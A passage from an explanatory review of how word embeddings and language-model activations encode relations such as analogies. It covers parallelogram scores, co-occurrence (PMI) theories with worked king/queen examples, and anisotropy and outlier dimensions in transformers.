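If the offsets of a relation are equally long, the OCS, which is their mean cosine, is approximately the fraction of their squared length that they share. For inflections, about 30 per cent is common to the whole relation, and the rest belongs to the individual word pair or is noise. For lexicographic relations, the common part is about 3 per cent. A PCS of 0.851 is compatible with offsets that are mostly different from each other, because the PCS depends only on the true cosines being higher than the shuffled ones.

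Some studies instead report the cosine between each offset and the average offset, which gives larger numbers. Fournier and colleagues work out how this measure relates to OCS. With 50 pairs and an OCS of 0.295, the mean cosine with the average offset is about 0.56. Even 50 unrelated offsets have a mean cosine of 0.14 with their average, because each offset is included in that average.

The two scores can also rank embeddings in opposite orders. On inflections, Numberbatch, an embedding that draws on external semantic knowledge as well as text, had a lower standard accuracy than word2vec (0.360 against 0.686) but a higher PCS (0.924 against 0.851). Fournier and colleagues also tested the fixed token vectors that the language model GPT-2 starts from. Their PCS was 0.651 on inflections, lower than word2vec's, and 0.732 on derivations, higher than word2vec's. These scores don't measure how parallel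 the offsets are in GPT-2's activations.

### Why plurals are regular and synonyms are not

An inflection changes little about a word except its grammar. "Student" and "students" occur in texts on the same subjects, and the words around them differ much as they do for the singular and plural of other nouns. Any other difference between the two words of a pair adds a component to their offset that other pairs don't share. Consistent with this, Fournier and colleagues found that relations with higher within-pair similarity also have a higher PCS.

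Derivations usually change a word more. Rogers and colleagues point out that "man" and "woman" combine with many of the same verbs, while going from "happy" to "happiness" or "govern" to "government" changes the part of speech and probably moves the vector further. The meaning can also change more for some pairs than for others. "Government" can mean an institution as well as the act of governing, while "happiness" means little more than being happy.

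Synonym pairs have no consistent direction because their order is arbitrary. A benchmark could list "sofa : couch" or "couch : sofa", and swapping the words reverses the offset. If the order in each pair were random, the cosines between offsets would average out to zero even if all the offsets lay along one line. Antonyms have the same problem, and each pair can also contrast in a different property. "Up" and "down" differ in height, while "clean" and "dirty" differ in cleanliness. A vector can represent one of these contrasts, but a single offset for "is the opposite of" would have to point in all of these directions at once.

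Relations that are not one-to-one conflict with parallel offsets. Chicago and Springfield, for example, are both in Illinois. If adding the same offset to either city's vector gave exactly the vector for Illinois, the two cities would have the same vector. If the offsets are parallel but can differ in length, the cities must still lie on one straight line through Illinois. Neither is plausible for cities that differ in size, history and much else.

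In the other direction, one state has many cities, but adding a single offset to "Illinois" gives a single point. Linzen's accuracy for US cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when he asked for the city instead of the state. Part of this drop may come from how many other words lie near the answer, because accuracy for common capitals, a one-to-one relation, also fell, from 0.90 to 0.53. BATS has many one-to-many relations, including colours of things, part and whole, and kinds of animal, all of them in the two semantic groups with a PCS close to 0.5.

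### People's own analogies

Benchmarks with one correct answer can't show whether the parallelogram describes how people understand analogies. Peterson and colleagues asked 486 people online to complete analogies taken from earlier studies and collected about 30 answers per question. People often disagreed, and the most common answer accounted for about half of the responses on average.

The researchers compared three rules for predicting these responses from word2vec and GloVe vectors. The parallelogram rule ranks words by their closeness to b + a* − a. A similarity rule ranks them only by their closeness to b. The nearest-neighbour rule, from a 1993 study of occupation words by Sadler and Shoben, ranks words by their closeness to b if a is closer to a* than to b, and otherwise by their closeness to a*.

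The similarity rule did at least as well as the parallelogram. When the two ranked a response differently in GloVe, the similarity rule ranked it higher 56.8 per cent of the time. For the most common responses, the parallelogram did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

People who are hurried or confused may just write down a related word, so Peterson and colleagues also collected direct judgments. In 6,200 comparisons, participants rated how similar the relations in two word pairs were on a scale from 1 to 7. The cosine between offsets predicted the ratings best for relations between an agent and an instrument, such as farmer : tractor. It failed completely for similar words, for contrasts and for pairs such as harmony : discordant, where the second word is something the first cannot be. Synonyms and antonyms also score low on BATS, which uses a list of right answers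 instead of human judgments. Peterson and colleagues suggest that for similar words the offset's short length is a better sign of the relation than its direction.

Two further experiments found patterns that no fixed offset can reproduce. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order. But when people rated 500 comparisons in both orders, the ratings differed significantly for 75 of them, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The relation angry : smile followed by exhausted : run got a mean rating of 4.76, and the reverse order got 2.36. People who see angry : smile first probably think "an angry person doesn't want to smile" and find that this also fits exhaustion and running. People who see exhausted : run first probably think "running makes a person exhausted", which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't make a person angry.

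The other pattern involves three word pairs. People accept nurse : patient :: mother : baby and mother : baby :: frog : tadpole, but not nurse : patient :: frog : tadpole. A mother both cares for her baby and is its parent. The first relation matches nurse and patient, and the second matches frog and tadpole. Peterson and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of such analogies break the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third can't be very far from each other. Nine of twelve triads broke it significantly. The test assumes a formula for converting ratings into distances, which the evidence from reversed order doesn't require.

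The offset between two fixed word vectors represents one relation, but these word pairs have several. Peterson and colleagues note that the results don't rule out parallelograms among vectors that change with context. Language model activations are vectors of this kind.

### Analogies written by language models

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) argue that people may recognize good analogies but be poor at producing them. If so, the parallelogram could describe well which analogies people find convincing even though it predicts their own answers badly. Liu and colleagues gave the 846 problems from Peterson and colleagues to six language models (GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma-3-27B) and collected 40 responses per model to each problem. Then 390 people rated how well the completed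 analogies preserved the relation, again from 1 to 7.

Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's answers, by small margins of 0.08 to 0.18 points. The advantage came from some people's weak answers. The most common answer made up 64 per cent of human responses and 85 per cent of the models' responses. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

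They then tried to predict when a model's answers would get higher ratings than the human ones. They used the cosine between the GloVe offsets of the two pairs, the GloVe similarity between the third word and the answer, and the answer's word frequency. The models' advantage was larger on problems where their answers were closer to a parallelogram (standardized coefficient 0.205) and smaller where their answers were more similar to the third word (−0.097). Less common words also got higher ratings. The parallelogram effect remained when the comparison included only the most common answers.

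This gives modest support to the parallelogram as a description of what people judge to be a good analogy. The correlation between offset cosine in GloVe and the ratings is 0.19, so the cosine accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. The parallelogram still had a worse average rank than plain similarity when predicting which words get written, for both people and models. Liu and colleagues point out that a few responses dominate the average rank, with 1 per cent of the completions accounting for half of the parallelogram's average rank for people and 80 per cent of it for the models.

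Liu and colleagues also trained a single transformation of all GloVe vectors so that 123,454 analogies formed better parallelograms, leaving out word pairs that occurred in the test answers. The parallelogram rule's top-ranked answer then matched a model's answer 13.0 per cent of the time, up from 6.3, and a person's answer 9.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.8. The correlation between ratings and the closeness of the answer to the parallelogram's fourth corner rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Liu and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the ratings follow the geometry itself and not a peculiarity of GloVe. But the training also used information about which word pairs share a relation, and a method that used the same information without parallelograms might have improved the results as much.

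All these results concern the words the models wrote and their positions in GloVe, an embedding separate from the models. A model's answer can complete a parallelogram in GloVe without the model having computed one. Liu and colleagues therefore took word representations from the residual stream of the four open-weight models, at every fourth layer. They entered each word either alone or as part of the analogy, and tested how well the cosine between the two offsets in these representations predicted the human ratings.

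Cosines computed from the models' internal activations predicted ratings much worse than GloVe did. The coefficient was 0.193 for GloVe. For words presented alone and averaged over layers, it was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three models. The coefficients were even lower when the words were presented within the analogy. Liu and colleagues report little evidence that the models represent analogies as parallelograms internally.

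This finding is about ratings, though, and a model could produce an answer by adding a consistent offset even if its internal cosines don't match human raters' preferences. Averaging over layers could also hide a strong effect in a few of them, and in many language models a few very large coordinates distort the raw cosine. The experiment also did not alter any offset inside a model to see whether the answer changes.

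## Why word co-occurrence produces parallel offsets

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrence statistics, the counts of how often words appear near each other in text. The partly parallel offsets in their embeddings must therefore come from these statistics.

### From counts to vectors

Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a corpus, and P(i,j) the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words occurred independently of each other, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from independence:

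PMI(i,j) = log [P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often. Two words that occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts have a PMI of log 20 ≈ 3.

Levy and Goldberg connected PMI to word2vec in another 2014 paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Skip-gram training with negative sampling draws k random words for every real neighbour and adjusts the vectors to distinguish the real neighbours from the random ones. Each word has one vector as a central word and another as a neighbour. Levy and Goldberg showed that, if the vectors have enough coordinates, the optimal dot product of word i's central vector and word j's neighbour vector is PMI(i,j) − log k. GloVe fits its dot products, plus an adjustable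 number for each word, to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. That number can absorb the word's frequency, so GloVe has nearly the same target.

Both methods therefore approximate a table of word pairs by dot products of short vectors, which is a form of matrix factorization. With 25,000 words the table has 625 million entries, too many for vectors of 300 coordinates to reproduce exactly. The best embedding with K coordinates uses the K eigenvectors of the table with the largest positive eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. The word's coordinate for that eigenvector is this number times the square root of the eigenvalue.

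### Earlier explanations and their assumptions

Suppose the dot products equal PMI exactly, and let χ be any context word. Subtracting PMI(queen, χ) from PMI(king, χ) cancels the frequency of χ and leaves

(king − queen) · χ = log [P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen)]

where P(χ | king) is the probability of finding χ near "king". The offset thus records, for every context word, how many times more often it occurs near "king" than near "queen". If this ratio is the same for "man" and "woman" whatever χ is, the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector. They are then identical, provided the context vectors span the whole space.

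A context word contributes to the interaction term when its co-occurrence ratios differ between the two word pairs. For example, "consort" probably occurs much more often near "queen" than near "king", but about equally rarely near "man" and "woman". Identical offsets for the two pairs cannot reproduce this difference.

Several explanations of word analogies assume that the co-occurrence ratios are constant. The argument also requires an embedding with enough coordinates to reproduce the whole PMI table, but real embeddings have only a few hundred. It doesn't predict which analogies will hold in a low-dimensional embedding, or how much the ratios can vary before an analogy fails.

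*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) derives the PMI target from a model of how text is generated. In this model, a topic vector drifts slowly at random, and the most probable words at each step are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the topic. The model mainly assumes that word vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions, which also helps to explain why analogies work in few dimensions. Perfectly even spreading would make all the important eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, but the measured eigenvalues vary widely.

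*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proves that an analogy holds exactly for a set of word pairs if and only if every pair has the same csPMI and some further conditions hold. One of these conditions is that the embedding reproduces the word-context table exactly. The proof makes no assumption about how text is generated. The csPMI of two words x and y is their PMI plus log P(x,y), so it depends on how often the two words occur near each other. Allen and Hospedales's *Analogies Explained* (2019) starts from paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if both predict nearly the same surrounding words, and the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" works when "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together. The vector sums are exact only if the words within each set occur independently, both overall and near any given context word.

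### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain where constant ratios could come from. They describe each word by a list of n binary attributes, such as male or female, royal or not, noun or adjective. In the simplest version all 2ⁿ combinations exist as words, and the two values of each attribute are equally common. Let x₁ to xₙ be the attributes of word i and y₁ to yₙ those of word j, each +1 or −1. The main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others:

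P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)) = (1 + r₁x₁y₁) × (1 + r₂x₂y₂) × … × (1 + rₙxₙyₙ)

Each attribute has a strength r between 0 and 1. Words that agree on the attribute occur together 1 + r times as often as they otherwise would, and words that disagree do so 1 − r times as often. If M is the table of these ratios, log M is the PMI table.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each xy is either +1 or −1, so log(1 + rxy) takes only two values, and a constant plus βxy fits both exactly, with β = ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. Hence

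log M(i,j) = constant + β₁x₁y₁ + β₂x₂y₂ + … + βₙxₙyₙ

Giving each word the coordinates √β₁·x₁, √β₂·x₂ and so on reproduces this table, apart from the constant, which is the same for all words and cancels from every offset. The embedding is therefore a factorized code that needs only n coordinates for 2ⁿ words. Analogies hold exactly whatever the strengths are. Korchinski and colleagues show that they still hold exactly when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. Because most words have no gender, they also analyze a variant with a neutral value, and find that the direction separating the two opposite values keeps the same eigenvalue.

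Factoring M itself gives a different result. For two attributes the product expands to

1 + r₁x₁y₁ + r₂x₂y₂ + r₁r₂(x₁x₂)(y₁y₂)

The last term requires a coordinate proportional to x₁x₂, the product of the word's two attributes. This is the interaction term of the four-point formula. With n attributes, there is a product term for every pair, every triple and so on.

### King and queen by hand

Let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender 0.5. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty (factor 1.6) and disagree on gender (factor 0.5), so their entry in M is 0.8. The whole table is:

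| M | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| queen | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| woman | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Dividing the "king" row by the "queen" row gives 3, ⅓, 3, ⅓, and dividing the "man" row by the "woman" row gives the same four ratios. Subtracting the rows gives different results for the two pairs. King − queen is (1.6, −1.6, 0.4, −0.4), and man − woman is (0.4, −0.4, 1.6, −1.6).

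The table consists of four copies of the 2 × 2 gender table (1.5 and 0.5), each multiplied by one entry of the 2 × 2 royalty table (1.6 and 0.4). Mathematicians call this a Kronecker product, and its eigenvalues are the products of the eigenvalues of the small tables. The royalty table has eigenvalues 2 and 1.2, and the gender table has 2 and 1. So M has the eigenvalues 4 for the constant, 2.4 for royalty, 2 for gender and 1.2 for their product. The embedding is then:

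| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| queen | 1 | 0.77 | −0.71 | −0.55 |
| man | 1 | −0.77 | 0.71 | −0.55 |
| woman | 1 | −0.77 | −0.71 | 0.55 |

With two coordinates, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, because the embedding represents only royalty. With three coordinates, the four words form an exact parallelogram. With all four coordinates, the embedding reproduces M exactly, but the words no longer form a parallelogram, and the cosine between king − queen and man − woman drops from 1 to 0.25. In general, this cosine is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the strength of royalty, so the gender offsets become less parallel as royalty has a stronger effect on co-occurrence.

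Factoring log M instead gives coordinates of ±0.83 for royalty and ±0.74 for gender. The product pattern has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so no choice of K can add an interaction.

With many attributes, M gives good analogies only if every single-attribute pattern has a larger eigenvalue than every product pattern. This condition holds if the strengths are small and nearly equal. If they vary widely, the product of two strong attributes can outrank a weak one. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, which is larger than a weak attribute's strength of 0.3. The embedding then represents the interaction between the two strong attributes before it represents the weak attribute.

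### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings from the Wikipedia co-occurrences of 10,000 words and tested them on the Google set of analogy questions. They added 0.01 to every entry of M before taking logarithms, because the logarithm would otherwise be minus infinity for word pairs that never occur together. Accuracy rose with the number of coordinates, then levelled off, and was always higher for log M than for M. In simulations with eight attributes, log M gave 100 per cent accuracy with eight or more coordinates, while M did well only when the coordinates included complete groups of patterns.

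The weaknesses of the benchmark apply here too. Without noise, the model also predicts a cosine of exactly 1 between offsets. Fournier and colleagues measured much lower cosines in word2vec, so the model describes only the component that real offsets have in common.

Korchinski and colleagues explain why the shared part survives so much disturbance. If N words carry an attribute, they all contribute to the same pattern, so the attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to N. Independent errors in the table have no common pattern, so their largest eigenvalue grows only with the square root of N. For 4,096 words, an attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of about 2,250, while errors of standard deviation 1 in every PMI entry produce eigenvalues up to about 128. Errors of this size multiply or divide a typical co-occurrence count by 2.7. In simulations with errors of about this size, accuracy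 could still be excellent, but it declined once K was large enough for the embedding to include many noise patterns.

Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes, so the researchers started with 12 attributes, kept a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 possible words and added noise. Dropping the other words removed more than 97 per cent of the co-occurrence table, but analogies still worked well in embeddings with 12 or more coordinates.

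Chiang and colleagues (2020) found that embeddings also still solve analogies after the deletion of every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues set these co-occurrences to zero in a test on Wikipedia, and accuracy hardly fell. The position of "queen" relative to "king" depends on how both words co-occur with thousands of others, such as "she", "his" and "daughter", so removing one co-occurrence entry per word changes little.

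This result also limits what the csPMI condition can explain. Deleting a pair's direct co-occurrences drastically changes its csPMI, yet the analogy remains in embeddings of moderate size. The condition requires exact reconstruction, and an embedding with enough coordinates for that would also reproduce the deleted entries. Consistent with this, Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies eventually break down at high K.

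### Learning one pattern after another

Word2vec doesn't compute eigenvectors. It starts from small random vectors and adjusts them step by step, and Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what this procedure does. They replaced the word2vec loss with a simpler approximation that is accurate for short vectors. In experiments the simplified model trained and performed much like word2vec, and its equations have an exact solution that depends only on the corpus statistics and the training settings. Its target is not PMI itself but

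M*(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

which equals 2·tanh(PMI/2). It is close to PMI when PMI is small and always stays between −2 and 2, so that rare pairs with extreme PMI can't dominate the fit.

The model learns the patterns of M* one at a time. If w is the current strength of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, training changes it at the rate

dw/dt = (λ − w²)·w

A small w grows exponentially at rate λ and stops growing when w² = λ. A pattern with an eigenvalue ten times larger therefore appears roughly ten times sooner. Stopping training early has much the same effect as using fewer coordinates.

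In the king and queen example, M* has eigenvalues of 2.43 for royalty, 1.88 for gender and 0.21 for their product. If each strength starts at 0.001, royalty appears at about t = 3, gender at 4 and the product at 29. Between t = 4 and t = 29, the four words form nearly an exact parallelogram. After that, the product lowers the cosine between the gender offsets to 0.80, still far above the 0.25 from M. The bounded target keeps most of the advantage of the logarithm. This example has only four words with perfectly independent attributes, and in a real corpus many other patterns have eigenvalues between 0.21 and 1.88.

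### Months, maps and trees

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to concepts that are not binary, such as time and place. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. The eigenvectors of a table of these co-occurrences are sine and cosine waves around the year, and the two slowest waves place the months on a circle. A linear probe can decode a month's position from these coordinates, but "one month later" has no constant offset. On the circle, the step from January to February is at right angles to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August.

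Binary and circular attributes can still combine additively. If season and the binary attributes affect co-occurrence independently, PMI is the sum of a seasonal part and one part for each binary attribute. Karkada and colleagues prove that these parts occupy orthogonal subspaces. An offset for gender or number would then be the same at every time of year.

When all co-occurrences between months were set to their chance level in the Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The information comes from seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". Ten of these words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

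The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, show similar shapes. Months form a circle, the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve, and the main patterns among US states vary smoothly across the map. With parameters taken from Wikipedia counts, the theory predicts the month and year curves well, although it generally misses their overall scale. But Karkada and colleagues removed co-occurrences only from the word embedding data and did not retrain Gemma, so the evidence for Gemma is only that the shapes match. Gemma also has patterns of its own. It splits numbers into digits, and years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations.

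Language model representations also depend on context. In word embeddings, "May" is out of place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it is out of place in every layer when the prompt is only "May", but the distortion fades from layer to layer when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". A co-occurrence table with one row per word can't explain this effect of context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to next-token prediction, the task on which language models train, and argues that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

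Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied "is-a" relations, such as the fact that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They measured the distance between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges words by these relations. The mean of M* falls by about 70 per cent with each additional step. If co-occurrence depends only on this distance, the eigenvectors separate large branches before small ones. In a tree of organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and later directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

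This theory predicts that offsets within different branches are orthogonal, not parallel. "Bird" and "fish" are each four steps away from both "flower" and "tree", so the four entries of M* that pair one of these animals with one of these plants are equal. The dot product of the offsets bird − fish and flower − tree is the sum of two of these entries minus the sum of the other two, which is zero. The offsets from "flower" to "bird" and from "tree" to "fish" do share a component, because both go from plants to animals.

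Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on samples of 15-word trees from WordNet by comparing the leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those of real vectors. Word2vec-style embeddings matched the theory much better than shuffled words did. So did the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the fixed vectors that the model compares with the final residual stream to compute each token's score. The theory also reproduced an earlier finding by Park and colleagues that the offset from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. They had derived this from how a concept direction ought to function in a model. Since it can evidently arise from word co-occurrence counts alone, finding it in a model is weak evidence that the model depends on it.

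The agreement was much weaker in the middle-layer activations of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the shuffled baselines. Before comparing activations, Nava and Wyart subtracted the mean vector of the vocabulary, because a component common to all vectors can make even shuffled words appear to fit the hierarchy. The test used single words as prompts and one layer per model, so it may underestimate how much hierarchy the activations contain. The theory works best for unembedding vectors, which are fixed for each token, as word embeddings are.

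## Shared directions and outlier dimensions that distort similarity

The mean vector that Nava and Wyart subtracted is a sign of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to share a few common directions instead of spreading evenly in all directions (isotropy). In many language models, the cosine between the activations of two random tokens is above 0.9, so a high cosine between two activations is by itself weak evidence that they are related. Cosines between offsets avoid only part of this problem.

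### Shared means and unstable coordinates

The vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) share only their first coordinate. Their dot product is 100 and each has a squared length of 109, so their cosine is 100/109 ≈ 0.92. Removing the common component (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), whose cosine is 0.

More generally, suppose every vector is the sum of a shared vector m and an individual part of length r, and that m and the individual parts are all at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two vectors is then |m|²/(|m|² + r²). For a cosine of 0.99, m has to be about ten times as long as each individual part.

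Subtracting one word's vector from another's removes the shared mean m, because (m + p) − (m + q) = p − q. The parallelism score uses only these offsets, so m doesn't change it. A linear probe whose threshold can move freely is also unaffected. But m raises the similarity between the two words of a pair, and it affects nearest-neighbour searches such as the analogy test, whose target point b + a* − a still contains one copy of m. The analogy test also scales every vector to length 1 first, which multiplies m by a slightly different factor for each word, so some of m remains in the offsets.

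A coordinate that takes very different values on different inputs causes more trouble, because it can make unrelated offsets look partly parallel or hide parallel ones. Suppose a change of concept moves 100 ordinary coordinates by +1 or −1, and the offsets in two contexts have a cosine of 0. Now add one coordinate that changes by 10 in both contexts. The dot product becomes 100 and each squared length becomes 200, so the cosine rises to 0.5. If the extra coordinate changes in opposite directions in the two contexts, the cosine is −0.5. If the 100 ordinary changes are identical in both contexts but the extra coordinate changes in opposite directions, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.

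### From word vectors to rogue dimensions

Word2vec and GloVe vectors have a large common mean, and most of what remains after subtracting it lies in about eight dimensions, according to *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017). In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed subtracting the mean and then deleting a few leading principal components. They reported better results on every kind of test they tried, including word similarity, analogies and text classification. The usual argument for deleting these components, set out in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), is that they encode word frequency, which arguably has little to do with meaning.

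In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found much stronger anisotropy in models whose word vectors depend on context. He measured the average cosine between random words in GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that learns by filling in missing words) and ELMo, an older recurrent model. Every layer except ELMo's input layer was anisotropic, and later layers were generally more so. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was close to 1.

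Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominate cosine similarity. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could compute each coordinate's share of the average cosine over 500,000 random token pairs. They then deleted the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²).

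| Vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
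| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

The four transformers have 768 coordinates per layer. In BERT's layer 11, deleting a single coordinate changes almost completely which tokens count as similar. Rogue dimensions like this one have a high variance as well as a large mean. A large constant coordinate would not have this effect, because it would raise all the cosines by about the same amount. Subtracting one vector from another removes only the mean.

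The imbalance is extreme in XLNet's last layer, where one coordinate averages 180 while the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

The values of rogue dimensions depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. If only one sentence of a pair ends in a full stop, much of the offset between their last-token activations may come from punctuation.

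Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related but rarer phenomenon. A massive activation is one coordinate of one token's vector with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B computes about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. They always occur in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while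 the median is 0.2.

These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent, but setting them to their averages did not change accuracy. They concluded that the model uses massive activations as constants, which also draw attention towards the tokens that have them. LLaMA2-7B also has ten coordinates with large values on many tokens, but none of them contains massive activations.

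A constant on one token can still enter an offset if researchers average over all the tokens of a sentence, a common way to get one vector per sentence. A constant of 2,557 adds about 256 to the affected coordinate of the average when the sentence has ten tokens, and 232 when it has eleven. This difference of 23 depends only on the number of tokens, yet it exceeds the length of an ordinary token's whole vector, which is about 19 if its 4,096 coordinates are roughly normally distributed with a median absolute value of 0.2. If French translations usually have more tokens than their English originals, this coordinate would shift in the same direction for most sentences, and the offsets would look parallel for a reason unrelated to language.

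Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to a single feed-forward layer, where the value of one input coordinate determines whether a token develops them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also attributes them to a single layer, specifically to its normalization step and feed-forward weights.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes outliers to the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and describes them as scaling factors for attention. Building such scaling into the model directly made the outliers unnecessary. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the rise of massive activations during pretraining closely tracks the model's accuracy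 when someone perturbs its token embeddings. These explanations are compatible, since a single layer could produce massive activations that both scale attention and help the model withstand perturbations.

### Information in outlier dimensions

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found that outlier coordinates often matter, so deleting them can remove useful information. They searched the last layers of eight open models for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs, and found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. Setting these to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Deleting the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

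When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier coordinates, most of the models predicted a small set of very common tokens, such as "the". They conclude that these coordinates make the models predict frequent words unless the other coordinates counteract them. A cosine between two last-layer activations therefore partly measures how strongly both raise the probability of common words. The pattern isn't universal, since Gemma 9B and OPT 13B lost less than half a point of accuracy. Most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers.

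Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then tried to solve each task with a threshold on the single coordinate with the highest variance. This gave an average accuracy of 79.7 per cent in GPT-2, compared with 81.9 for the full model, and 69.4 per cent in BERT, compared with 83.6. The result shows that deleting a high-variance coordinate can delete the concept under study. It doesn't show that ordinary pretrained models store their concepts in outlier coordinates, because fine-tuning rewarded these models for making exactly the distinctions tested.

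### Whether anisotropy is inherent to self-attention

An older explanation is that training on next-word prediction repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a shared direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which should be much less affected by rare tokens. All of them were strongly anisotropic in at least one layer, and some were more anisotropic than ordinary models. Speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were close to isotropic.

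Godey and colleagues then added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. As they lengthened the vector, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. Across training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average vectors that attention compares drifted along a common line as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues infer that training favours sharp attention, and that sharp attention produces anisotropy.

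But two of their vision transformers had low average cosines, one of them in every layer, and their evidence from training covers only one model. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the larger Pythia language models have nearly isotropic embeddings. These counterexamples are evidence that anisotropy is not inherent, although attention may still make it more likely. Models with low anisotropy can still have outlier coordinates. Macocco and colleagues found 36 in the last layer of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

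### Measurements on recent models

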